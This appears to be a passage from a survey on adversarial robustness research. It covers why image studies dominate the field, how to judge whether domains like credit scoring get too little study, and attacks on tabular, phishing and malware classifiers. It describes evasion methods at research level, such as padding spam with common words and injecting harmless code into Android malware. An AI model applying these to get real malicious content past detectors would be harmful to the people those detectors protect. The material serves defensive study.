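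If a filter blocks every message with a score above 3 and a spam message scores 5, the spammer could send test messages to find three words that are common in ordinary mail and lower the score by 1 each. Adding them at the bottom would bring the score down to 2, and the message would get through with its advertisement unchanged. This attack needs no gradients and works on separate words, so the form of the input didn't prevent the field from starting with text.

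Security researchers also developed much of the field's vocabulary. Barreno and colleagues distinguished attacks that evade a trained model from those that corrupt its training data. In 2007, machine-learning and security researchers held a joint workshop at NIPS (now NeurIPS). A special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* introduced ideas about threat models and measuring performance under attack that researchers still use. Tekeste and colleagues criticise several recent surveys for treating 2014 as the beginning of the field, when the first results on fooling deep image classifiers, available since 2013, appeared at a conference.

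Research on security started earlier, but this added few papers because the field was still small. Only 313 of the preprints in Adversa's count date from before 2018. Even if all of them had been about security, the preprints on images from a single later year would have outnumbered them.

Image classification was one of the first areas in which deep learning excelled. Ott and colleagues found that this led to intense activity and continuous progress on its benchmarks from 2013 onwards, earlier than for most other tasks. By the time researchers learned how to fool image classifiers, many of their colleagues already had the models, data and code to repeat the experiment. Malware researchers had to do more, such as checking that an altered program still ran and still did harm.

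The image results were also more surprising than spammers' attempts to evade filters, and probably interested more people. An invisible change to an image could make an accurate classifier mistake one object for another, which raised questions about what neural networks learn, even for researchers who did not care about security. Croce and colleagues list several uses of robustness to small changes that have nothing to do with attackers, including making models easier to interpret and to adapt to new tasks. A new way to evade a spam filter has fewer uses outside security.

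A better version of the historical explanation is that robustness research follows whichever kind of model is most popular when the research expands. This fits the growth of image research after 2013 and the later move to language models. It does little to explain why those models became popular, and it mainly explains raw numbers of papers. It would be wrong if robustness researchers had stayed with images while most of machine learning turned to language.

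Security hasn't disappeared, either. It comes second only to vision in the database of Shapira and colleagues.

### Incentives

An attack on an image makes a good demonstration because two photographs can look the same while the model calls one a panda and the other something else. The survey by Tocchetti and colleagues covers all domains, but it begins with a Tesla that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light and another that was misled by stickers on the road. An altered row in a table is less striking because the reader needs to know what the columns mean and whether the changes are possible.

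If visible demonstrations attract researchers, attacks that people can see, hear or read should receive more attention than equally serious attacks on tabular data. The popularity of attacks on chatbots fits this explanation, since anyone can read the reply that the chatbot was supposed to refuse to give. But this evidence is anecdotal, and chatbots are popular for many other reasons. A fairer test would compare citations of papers with and without a striking example, all on the same data type. If the examples made no difference, the explanation would have little support.

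Peer review could have a stronger effect. Dehghani and colleagues write that reviewers often complain that a paper did not test its method on a particular well-known dataset. They argue that researchers respond by choosing safe datasets, whether or not these suit the problem. Longjohn and colleagues likewise describe reusing earlier papers' datasets as the default, and add that the field undervalues creating new ones.

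To support their argument, Dehghani and colleagues did a small check of papers with more than 500 citations that propose improvements to pretrained language models. All of them used GLUE, a collection of language tests, which shows how standard it had become among successful papers. But the check can't show how papers that used other tests fared, because it would have left out any with few citations.

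Rolnick and colleagues report the same problem from the perspective of people who develop machine learning for particular applications. In their experience, reviewers who don't know the datasets in a paper often ask for results on standard ones, even when the paper's datasets are published and of high quality. Some reviewers also dismiss whole fields, such as agriculture or healthcare, as too narrow. The familiar standard datasets include ImageNet, MS COCO (photographs) and OpenAI Gym (simulated tasks for learning by trial and error), which received 26,000 citations in 2023 alone.

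The published reviews of one paper illustrate the problem. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Batches* (Venkatesh and Steinbach, 2022) proposed a way to detect attacked images and tested it on MNIST and two biomedical datasets, one of tissue samples and one of abdominal scans. Venkatesh and Steinbach submitted the paper to a workshop on adversarial machine learning and later published the reviewers' comments with their own replies. One reviewer thought results on CIFAR-10 would be more convincing. The other called the dataset too simple, requested CIFAR-10 at least, and asked why the paper used medical data.

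The reviewers' requests are easy to defend, however. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that researchers now consider MNIST essentially solved, with the best models about 99.87% accurate. The biomedical images in the study are only 28 by 28 pixels, and the classifiers were at least 96% accurate on all three datasets, so the reviewers may have wanted harder data. The second reviewer also asked when anyone would attack a medical image, which is a reasonable question about the threat model. Venkatesh and Steinbach answered that automated systems process insurance claims worth large sums. All the datasets contain images, so the exchange is not direct evidence about tables or speech.

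Familiar datasets also make it harder for researchers to choose data that flatter their method. But reviewers may demand these datasets more often than this problem justifies, and so keep good papers on other domains out of the main conferences. Some conferences publish their reviews, including those of rejected papers, so researchers could test this. They could compare robustness papers on tables with those on images that received similar scores for technical quality, and count how often reviewers asked for a standard dataset and how often the papers were rejected. If both rates were the same for tables and images, that would count strongly against this explanation.

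### Ranking the explanations and testing them

The form of the input is the best-supported explanation for the lack of research on adversarial attacks on tables. The mechanism is clear, and the healthcare review found the expected difference between attacks and other kinds of robustness. The form of the input explains much less of the lack of research on natural perturbations or speech.

Benchmarks are the second-strongest explanation. It is well documented that research concentrates on a few datasets, but not how this affects the balance between domains, and robustness benchmarks appeared too late to have started vision's lead. History ranks third because the dates fit the idea that robustness research followed popular models, but many other things changed in the same years. Incentives rank fourth because the evidence is mostly the experience of people who submit papers. Secrecy ranks last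 as a general explanation, though it may matter a great deal in finance.

These causes can also work together. Reviewers could not demand results on CIFAR-10 if the dataset did not exist, and it became popular partly because images are easy to work with. Separating the effects of these causes requires events that change one cause but not the others.

| Event | Explanation it tests | Where papers should increase |
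|---|---|---|
| A leaderboard for datasets that were already public | Benchmarks | Studies using those datasets |
| Attack software for tables, without new data | Form of the input | Attacks, including those on older datasets |
| The first large public dataset from a private field | Secrecy | All robustness research in that field |
| New instructions for a conference's reviewers | Incentives | That conference, but not others |

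The growth of language models affects every domain, so comparing counts before and after the event in one domain would not be enough. The comparison also needs a second domain that did not experience the event but had followed a similar trend until then. Suppose robustness papers rise from 2% to 3% of all papers on tables after a leaderboard appears, and from 2% to 2.4% in the comparison domain over the same period. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 0.6 percentage points. To check for reverse causation, researchers should also see whether the share for tables had already begun to rise faster before the leaderboard appeared.

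TabularBench is an obvious candidate for such a study. The relative decline after 2021 makes it unlikely that the benchmark merely followed a wave of interest. But it offers data, attacks and a leaderboard together, so an increase in papers would not show which of them was responsible. Papers by its creators would have to be counted separately, since the creators would probably have continued their research anyway.

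The small number of papers is a bigger obstacle. Dyrmishi and colleagues found 47 papers on tabular attacks from 2020 to early 2025, or about 20 every two years. If the two years after a benchmark's launch produced 30, the increase of 10 could easily be chance, since it would be only 1.4 times its standard error (√(20 + 30) ≈ 7.1). An increase to 40 would be 2.6 times its standard error. A single benchmark would therefore have to roughly double the number of papers before anyone could be confident of its effect. Detecting a smaller effect would require combining several benchmark launches in different domains.

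## How to judge whether a domain gets too little study

The activity index cannot show whether a domain gets too little robustness research, because it compares papers with other papers, not with the models people depend on. If every bank scored loan applicants with a kind of model that few researchers write about, credit scoring could have an average index and still be badly neglected. Judging whether a domain is neglected requires a standard for how much research it needs, and at least four standards are plausible.

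### Four standards of need

One standard is how widely people use a domain's models, since a weakness in a common kind of model affects more decisions. Another, which may matter more, is the harm from each failure. A system that wrongly refuses welfare benefits can leave a family without income, while a mistake by an app that sorts holiday photographs wastes a few seconds of its user's time, though the app may run a billion times a day.

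Exposure to attackers depends on who gains from an error and whether they can reach the model. Spammers gain whenever a filter lets a message through, and they can send as many as they like. Almost nobody gains from fooling the photo app. The spam filter ranks high on both use and exposure, the photo app on use, and the benefits system on harm. Exposure has no bearing on natural perturbations, which need no attacker. For example, the benefits system can fail when a clerk mistypes a date of birth.

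The fourth standard is how far findings from other domains apply. A domain needs less research of its own if those findings cover most of what it needs, however important its models are.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, combine harm and exposure in a simple model of when robustness is worth its price. An ordinary model has accuracy $A$, and making it robust lowers its accuracy by $z$. A share $p$ of all inputs are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and an error caused by an attack costs $c_a$. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as any others. The two models then cost the same when:

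$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a p = (1-A+z)\left[c_n(1-p) + c_a p\right]$$

Solving for $z$ gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting, where $r = c_a/c_n$ is the cost of a successful attack relative to an ordinary error:

$$z^* = \frac{rpA}{1-p+rp}$$

If the standard model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks, and a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary error, the robust model can give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, which leaves it at 94.05%. If a successful attack costs ten times as much, the limit rises to 8.7 points. Raff and colleagues explain why an attack can cost much more than an ordinary error in lending. An ordinary borrower who should not have received a loan may return the money, or a court may order repayment, whereas a fraudster may already have moved it abroad.

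How often a model is used also matters, because a robust model costs more to build. If the extra cost is $D$, each error costs $c$, and the model makes $N$ predictions, robustness is worth paying for when $Nc(pA - z) > D$. A large lender can spread the extra cost over millions of loan applications. Methods developed for other domains can also reduce $D$ or $z$.

Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build robust models. That conclusion depends heavily on $p$, which a company can estimate by having experts check a random sample of predictions. For research policy, the same calculation can support more study of a domain, because a domain where robustness reduces accuracy too much may need better methods. Their calculation covers only attacks, so it cannot show that a company may ignore missing values or a recession.

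### Use and access in practice

Few figures exist on which models companies use or who can access them. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They recruited participants between April and July 2023 through social media, personal contacts and online communities, and excluded people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Participants with several projects described one.

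The sample is reasonable for a first look but a poor basis for comparing industries. About three quarters of the employers had their headquarters in Europe or North America. Healthcare accounted for 15.5% of participants and cybersecurity for 13.7%, but finance and insurance for only 4.8%, or about 13 people. Grosse and colleagues give a margin of error of around six percentage points, but that figure assumes a random sample, and the participants were volunteers from LinkedIn and Slack.

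For 4.1% of participants, outsiders had the access needed for a white-box attack, and for 34.6% they had the access needed for a black-box attack. Both percentages are of all participants, including those who skipped some of the questions, so the shares among those who answered are somewhat higher. By comparison, around 55% of the vision attacks in Shapira and colleagues' database were white-box.

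White-box research is still relevant to systems whose internals attackers can't see, because it shows how badly a model can fail and because attackers can prepare adversarial examples on one model and try them on another. But companies in a domain with many published white-box attacks don't necessarily face many such attacks.

For black-box attacks, the number of queries (inputs) an outsider may submit also matters. About 15.5% of participants allowed outsiders fewer than 100 queries, and about as many set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range needed by the attacks in eight of the 11 black-box papers in the comparison. An attack that needs 500 queries also works on the 24% of systems that allow 1,000 or more, so the mismatch is smaller than the 4.8% figure suggests.

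Grosse and colleagues compared the size of the data used in research and practice, but not its type. Of the participants, 27.2% worked with inputs of 10 to 100 features, and another 25.8% with 100 to 1,000. Datasets like ImageNet were not among the common answers. A square colour image made of 100 numbers would be less than six pixels wide, so most inputs in the 10-to-100 group were probably table rows or short signals. Some of the features may have been extracted from images, like the tumour measurements in the healthcare review.

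One of the two most common combinations was 10 to 100 features with 100,000 to 100 million training examples. A large bank's loan records would fit, but Grosse and colleagues name no academic dataset that does. They name three for the same number of features with 1,000 to 100,000 examples, but one of these, the iris dataset, has only four features and 150 examples. Research and practice therefore overlap less than the comparison suggests.

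The survey also found that 37.8% of participants relied on an expert in the field where they applied their model. Attackers may need similar expertise to know which changes are possible. The survey is the best available evidence that small, table-like inputs are more common in industry than in robustness research, but it counts projects rather than decisions, so it cannot show how many people each kind of model affects.

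### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) compared robustness research with attacks on working systems. Some of the team worked at Meta or at the security companies Norton and Robust Intelligence, which gave them access to information that academics rarely get.

According to one description of how Facebook blocks spam, the company uses four defences in sequence. It looks for signs that a script is acting, checks whether the account is fake or stolen, looks for behaviour typical of spammers, and only then uses a classifier to examine the post. A spammer whose post fails usually cannot tell which defence stopped it. An attack that needs thousands of queries may therefore never reach an image classifier at the last stage, even if it would easily fool that classifier in a laboratory.

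Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples in the records of a commercial phishing detector. Phishing pages imitate a company's website to steal passwords, and this detector used several image classifiers to recognise them from screenshots. In July 2022, its classifications of 9,174 pages were uncertain. The researchers examined about 4,600 of these pages until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples.

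The attackers used simple methods. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, and cropped images on 20. Some just left the logo out. The researchers could not rule out the use of gradients, but these methods did not require them.

The search covered only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. The detector would classify a very good adversarial example as harmless with high confidence, so no analyst would have looked at it. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks are rare.

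The number of queries an attack uses is a poor measure of the effort it takes. In a 2021 contest, participants had to alter ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners had planned to copy the detectors with a method that needed many queries, but switched to careful changes in the pages' code when they saw how few queries the leaders were using. They submitted their last entry on day 42, whereas the team that used 608 queries was one person who finished on day 12.

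Cost also explains why some companies give adversarial examples low priority. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that computing such an example costs a criminal little compared with building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable pattern. Berlin also asked why a company should start with this threat when so many simpler attacks already get through.

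Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) reached a similar view in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, after examining systems that had millions of users and whose software they could fully access. Weaknesses often came from the way ordinary code combined the outputs of several models. Even with complete knowledge of a system, attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt.

Outsiders rarely see the model, but antivirus software is an exception because anyone can buy it and take it apart. Raff and colleagues describe how researchers extracted a list of trusted files from the Cylance antivirus program, copied text associated with that list into malicious files, and got the program to accept them. Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few workable defences in this case.

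Robustness research at security conferences has not closely matched these threats. Apruzzese and colleagues examined all 88 papers on attacks and defences for machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% included experiments on images, close to Adversa's 65% for preprints from the 2010s. Only 5%, or about four papers, dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. 89% covered only neural networks, although many companies use decision trees on tabular data.

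The share of papers using images fell from over 75% in 2019 to about 50% in 2021, while work on audio grew. The yearly totals are small (23, 24 and 41 papers), so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact percentages.

The evidence on attackers dates from 2023 or earlier, which limits what it shows about exposure today. Language models can now write much of the tool that Berlin described, so the argument that attacks take too much effort has probably weakened. It may have weakened most in domains where attackers used to need specialist knowledge, such as a network protocol's rules.

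### The legal requirement

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, is one official guide to where failure matters. It places strict duties on high-risk uses, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their lifetime.

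Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those caused by interaction with people, and to resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses. Developers must also take measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". Grosse and colleagues consider that qualification crucial because outsiders' access varies so much between systems.

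The article sets no minimum robust accuracy, but it calls on the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which tabular data and speech need more than images do. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues find shortcomings in these provisions and try to bring the legal terms closer to those used in machine-learning research.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates do not depend on the standards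 being ready.

Systems already in use on those dates are generally exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit model without having to meet Article 15. Public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

Several of the listed uses commonly rely on tabular data. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples of each kind:

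| Listed use | Typical information | Usual data type |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | Payment behaviour, income | Table |
| Social housing and benefits | Income, household size, age, employment | Table |
| Life insurance | Age, health, family history, occupation | Table |
| Sorting emergency calls | What the caller says | Speech and text |

Other high-risk uses depend on different kinds of data. The European Commission's *AI Act* page mentions software that sorts CVs or scores exams, which usually works on text, and remote biometric identification, which often works on images. The 2026 amendment introduces separate codes for bodies that assess high-risk systems, depending on whether the systems process structured data, signals and audio, text, or images and video. An assessor of credit models will need test methods for tabular data, but only five of the 53 papers on tabular attacks cover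 finance.

The list identifies potential harm but is a poor guide to exposure to attack. The credit-scoring entry in Statewatch's *Annex I* exempts systems that detect financial fraud, even though these systems face determined attackers every day and would rank near the top on exposure. Lawmakers wrote the entry to protect people from wrongful credit decisions rather than to protect banks from criminals.

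### The case for concentrating on images

A domain can score high on need and still not be the best place for the next study. The case for continuing to work mainly on images runs as follows:

1. Images are cheap to test on.
2. Shared tests speed up progress.
3. General lessons about robustness carry over to other kinds of data.
4. Researchers therefore help every domain most by concentrating on images.

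Robustness is easy to test on images mainly because the datasets, trained models and attack software already exist. Evtimov and colleagues object that these easy tests are based on the wrong kind of attacker. Most of the attackers that matter cannot make tiny changes to the pixels a model receives, and they are not limited to tiny changes. They may have to put a sticker on a road sign or project a false image onto a road, and such attacks are much harder to test. In video, a physical object may fool the model in some frames and fail in others.

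Quick tests on image models are worth running because they can eliminate bad defences before anyone runs a realistic test. They don't help a lender, whose model may be a set of decision trees. Experiments on small tables also need little computing power. The main extra work is determining which altered rows are possible, and a team that publishes the constraints for a dataset saves others from repeating it.

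Evtimov and colleagues credit common tasks and benchmarks with some of the most important advances in machine learning. But they object that a benchmark sets fixed limits on what the attacker can do, while real attackers adapt. Defences with high robust accuracy have repeatedly failed once attackers knew how they worked.

Organisers can answer this objection by letting attackers adapt during the test, as in the phishing contest. But contestants there altered the code of web pages, so the example undermines the case for concentrating on images. The contest shows that a shared test can work in a neglected domain, and the benefit of shared tests is a reason to build more of them in such domains.

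Whether a domain gets too little study then depends on whether lessons from image research carry over to it, which the next three sections examine method by method. They may not, because image research deals mostly with neural networks and small changes to continuous numbers, and many tabular systems involve neither. Someone who defends the focus on images can reply that the most useful lessons are about how to test, such as assuming that the attacker knows the defence, which applies to any type of data.

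The Cylance case supports part of this reply. Raff and colleagues recognised the attack as a rediscovery of the 2005 "good word" attack on spam filters. The lesson from text also applied to malware, but nobody had acted on it in time. Even when a lesson carries over in principle, developers may not notice it until someone studies the problem in their own domain.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not quite follow. The premises are about the benefits of image research as a whole, but a researcher choosing a project needs to know what one more study would add. The first papers on fooling image classifiers changed how people understood neural networks. Thousands more have followed, so researchers will probably learn less from another attack on CIFAR-10 than from a careful first attack on a table of patient records. The argument is therefore a good defence of the field's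 early concentration on images but a much weaker reason to continue it.

### Credit scoring and phishing detection compared

Credit scoring from tables and phishing detection from screenshots rank differently on the four standards.

| Standard | Credit scoring | Phishing detection | Greater need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Common among lenders, but without a reliable count | Hundreds of thousands of pages a month for one detector | Unclear |
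| Harm | Wrongful refusals and unpaid loans; high-risk under EU law | Stolen passwords and money; not a listed high-risk use | Credit scoring |
| Exposure | Applicants gain from approval, but get few, slow answers | Attackers try constantly and can make new pages cheaply | Phishing detection |
| Findings from elsewhere | Few methods fit tables with constraints and decision trees | Much image research applies, including work on blur | Credit scoring |

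The formula from Raff and colleagues shows how the balance between harm and exposure depends on costs. Suppose, using invented figures, that both models are 95% accurate, and that attacks make up 5% of inputs to the phishing detector but only 0.1% of loan applications. If a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary error, it is worth giving up to 4.75 points of accuracy to make the phishing detector robust, but less than 0.1 points for the credit model.

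If a fraudulent loan costs 20 times as much as an ordinary error, the limit for the credit model rises to 1.9 points. It passes the phishing detector's limit at a ratio of about 53. If fraudsters disappear with the full amount, the ratio could plausibly be that high when most ordinary errors are refusals of sound applicants, which cost the lender only the lost profit, but it could not when most are loans that also go unpaid. The calculation includes only the lender's costs, so it leaves out the harm to a person who is wrongly refused a mortgage.

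On this evidence, credit scoring deserves new research more than phishing detection does, mainly because people who build phishing detectors can borrow so much from work on images. Lenders first need to know how their decisions change when applicants round, omit or misstate the few figures they control, so studying this should come before more work on gradient attacks.

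## Moving attacks and adversarial training to another domain

An attack designed for photographs will run on almost any model that takes numbers as input, but the result may mean little in the new domain. Moving an attack or a defence properly takes four steps:

1. Restate the perturbation set so that it contains the changes that could happen in the new domain.
2. Keep the search for adversarial examples inside that set.
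3. Train the model on the examples that the search finds.
4. Test the trained model with an attack suited to the new domain, preferably one that played no part in the training.

The first step is to define which changes an attacker may make to an input. Image researchers can do this in one line by choosing a distance measure and a limit on it, but for tables, text and software this step often takes most of the effort.

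### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard gradient attack on image models. It repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps and returns to the perturbation set after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(h(x^t), y)\right)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ replaces any point outside $S(x)$ with the nearest point inside it. If a pixel starts at 100 and the budget is 8, a step that would take it to 110 ends at 108.

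Adversarial training runs such an attack during training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its goal as:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(h_\theta(x'), y)\right]$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the numbers that training adjusts, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the data. The maximisation is the attack, and the minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. For each batch of images, the developer runs PGD against the current model, keeps the original labels, and updates the model. Keeping the labels is safe only if every member of $S(x)$ has the same correct label as $x$.

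The method also depends on PGD coming close to the worst case. To check this, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image. The runs ended at many different altered images, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. A single run is therefore usually a good guide to what gradient attacks can achieve on such a model. The team's best CIFAR-10 model was still only 46% accurate under the strongest attack they tried.

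In tabular data, the possible rows may form separate groups with impossible rows between them, so an attack that moves in small steps can get stuck in one group.

### A loan record that breaks a rule

Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant who earns 40,000 euros and asks for a loan of 10,000. The record also stores the ratio of loan to income, 0.25. The lender has checked the income, so the applicant can change only the amount requested. The model treats a low ratio as a sign of low risk, so an image-style attack lowers the ratio while leaving the loan and income unchanged.

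| Record | Income | Loan | Stored ratio | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40,000 | 10,000 | 0.25 | Yes |
| After an image-style step | 40,000 | 10,000 | 0.20 | No |
| After repair | 40,000 | 10,000 | 0.25 | Yes, but identical to the original |
| With a smaller loan | 40,000 | 8,000 | 0.20 | Yes |

Nobody could submit the second record, because the lender's software calculates the ratio from the other two columns. Repairing the record by recalculating the ratio undoes the attack, so the attack can make progress only by changing the loan.

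Checking the format of each column would not catch this error. AURORA, the testing tool by Silva and colleagues, can round whole-number columns and keep exactly one category active. But all of its listed conditions for an invalid row concern category columns, so the impossible loan record would apparently pass as valid.

Changing a record can also change its correct label, so even a realistic altered record may not be an adversarial example. An applicant who borrows 8,000 instead of 10,000 has less to repay, so a model that rejects the larger loan but approves the smaller one may be right. Counting this as a successful attack would make the model look less robust than it is. Adversarial training would do more harm, because it would label the smaller loan a bad risk and teach the model to refuse it.

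A request for 9,900 euros is a better test, since a difference of 100 euros hardly changes the risk. A false income of 50,000 euros is also a better test if the lender does not check incomes, because it lowers the stored ratio to 0.20 without making the applicant more likely to repay.

The tabular review by Dyrmishi and colleagues treats feasibility and the preservation of meaning as separate requirements. Software can check feasibility once somebody has written down the rules, but with loan data, for example, deciding whether the correct answer has changed takes knowledge of lending.

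### Searching with written rules

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, adapted PGD to tables with feasibility constraints. A user writes down which columns the attacker cannot change, the range and type of each column, and the relations between columns. The resulting attack, CAPGD, maximises the loss minus a penalty for broken rules:

$$L'(x) = L(h(x), y) - \sum_i \mathrm{penalty}(x, \omega_i)$$

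Each $\omega_i$ is a rule. Its penalty is zero if the record obeys the rule, and otherwise measures how far the record is from obeying it. For the impossible loan record, the penalty could be the gap between the stored ratio and the true one, 0.05. The attack can close this gap by raising the ratio or lowering the loan, so the penalty can steer the attack towards the loan of 8,000.

After each step, CAPGD also repairs the record by recalculating any column that a rule defines with a formula. In a simple case, this repair can interfere with the penalty. If the model uses only the ratio, each gradient step changes the ratio but not the loan, and the repair reverses that change before the penalty has any effect.

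CAPGD also starts from a random record near the original, which may avoid this trap. Another solution is to search over the loan alone and calculate the ratio inside the model, so the gradient includes the loan's effect on the prediction through the ratio.

Simonetto and colleagues combined CAPGD with MOEVA, a genetic search that needs no gradients. MOEVA keeps a population of altered records and recombines and mutates the best ones. The combined attack, CAA, runs the slower genetic search only where CAPGD has failed. Djilani and colleagues used CAA on the tabular foundation models described earlier.

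The next table shows results for some of the neural networks in the study, all designed for tabular data. CPGD is an earlier gradient attack that used the penalty but reduced its step size on a fixed schedule, whereas CAPGD reduces it only when progress stalls.

| Data and network | Accuracy without attack (%) | Under CPGD (%) | Under CAPGD (%) | Under CAA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses, RLN | 94.4 | 92.8 | 12.6 | 10.8 |
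| Credit, RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Credit, STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 | 53.6 |
| Botnet traffic, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 |

The RLN credit model would have seemed perfectly robust to anyone who tested it with CPGD. Even a good gradient attack isn't enough to test robustness. On the botnet data, which record traffic from hijacked computers, CAPGD had no effect on any of the five networks, but the genetic search reduced TabNet's accuracy to zero.

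Measured robustness also depends on how long the attack searches. With the standard 100 rounds of genetic search, RLN's robust accuracy on botnet traffic under CAA was 94.0%. It fell below 40% with 200 rounds and to zero with 1,000. Two other networks, STG and TabTransformer, stayed robust throughout. A short search on tabular data can therefore greatly overstate a model's robustness, so researchers should add rounds until robust accuracy stops falling.

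### Learning the rules from data

Writing the rules by hand requires someone who knows the data. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) instead extracts them automatically from the training table as denial constraints, each of which lists comparisons that cannot all be true of the same two records.

For the loan data, a denial constraint could rule out any application that has the same income as another but a larger loan and a smaller ratio. Suppose the training data include a loan of 9,000 to somebody who earns 40,000, with a ratio of 0.225. Comparing the altered record with this one rules out a ratio of 0.20 for a loan of 10,000, but not 0.24, which is also impossible because the correct ratio is 0.25. Learned rules of this kind only approximate the formula.

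CaFA then attacks the model with a version of PGD called TabPGD. TabPGD scales each step to the range of the column, rounds values that must be whole numbers, and moves from one valid category to another. An extension reruns the attack several times and freezes the least useful column after each run, so fewer columns change. Finally, a solver, a program that finds values satisfying logical rules, changes as few columns as it can to make the record obey the learned rules.

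The rules have to accept real records and reject impossible ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured both on a bank's marketing data, using records they had deliberately made impossible.

| Set of rules | Real records accepted (%) | Impossible records rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| An older learning method, 51,000 rules | 99.1 | 7.9 |
| Denial constraints, 5,000 rules | 88.3 | 75.1 |
| Denial constraints, 3.5 million rules | 14.4 | 100 |

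They chose the set of 5,000 rules, which misses about a quarter of the impossible records in the test and rejects about one in nine real records. A "feasible" success rate under these rules is therefore only an estimate.

A small case study tested whether the altered records could become working web pages. The team collected 11 real phishing pages, used CaFA's output as instructions for editing them, and got up to about 55% of them past a detector they had trained. With 11 pages, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 25% and 80%.

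A version of CaFA that ignored the learned rules and just changed as few columns as possible matched this result, partly because the rules missed subtle relations between different kinds of link on a page. A lender with a short list of known formulas would probably be safer writing them down than learning them. Learned rules are more useful for a table with hundreds of columns and no documentation.

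CaFA may also be too slow for adversarial training, which would require running it on every batch. The CaFA paper suggests that relaxing the final correction could help.

### From features to working programs

A loan applicant can type a new amount into a form, but a malware author can change the numbers a detector extracts from a program only by changing the program. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the programs the problem space and the extracted numbers the feature space.

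They set four conditions for a realistic change to a program. The attacker must be able to make the change automatically, and the program must still do what it did before. The changed program must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change must survive cleaning steps such as removing unused code. A feature-space attack usually does not directly check any of these conditions.

Editing a program also changes features that the attacker didn't choose. To add a particular function call, the attacker may also have to add valid inputs for that call and extra libraries. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features, $\eta$. An attacker who aims for $x + \delta$ gets $x + \delta + \eta$, and $\eta$ can make the detector more or less likely to flag the program.

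"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" proves that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack succeeds under the same feature rules. The reverse doesn't hold in general, but it does if the attacker knows how to make every permitted feature change. This is roughly true of images because an attacker can set each pixel separately.

A successful attack on a table of malware features is a warning to defenders that a working program might evade the detector, but it doesn't prove that one could. If no change allowed by the attack's rules evades the detector, the program is safe under those rules. But a search can miss a successful change that exists, as in the botnet results.

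Attacks on real programs are practical. Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack on Android malware detectors that adds code from harmless apps to malicious ones, leaving the malicious part intact. In experiments with 170,000 apps, it evaded a leading detector and a version of that detector designed to resist attacks. The attack took a few minutes per app on average.

### Training on impossible examples

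Realistic attacks are slow, so training on unrealistic examples that are quick to generate would save time if the protection carried over. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it does in text classification, botnet detection and malware detection. The realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long per example as the fastest unrealistic attack for the same task. Generating 1,500 altered malware programs at 45 seconds each takes about 19 hours.

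The table gives robust accuracy under realistic attacks. For text, the attack is PWWS, which replaces words with synonyms.

| Task | Ordinary training (%) | Trained on unrealistic examples (%) | Trained on realistic examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 12.2 | 19.6 | 27.5 |
| Offensive tweets | 18.5 | 28.0 | 45.0 |
| News topics | 32.4 | 39.9 | 45.7 |
| Botnet traffic, Neris | 0 | 100 | 100 |
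| Botnet traffic, Rbot | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

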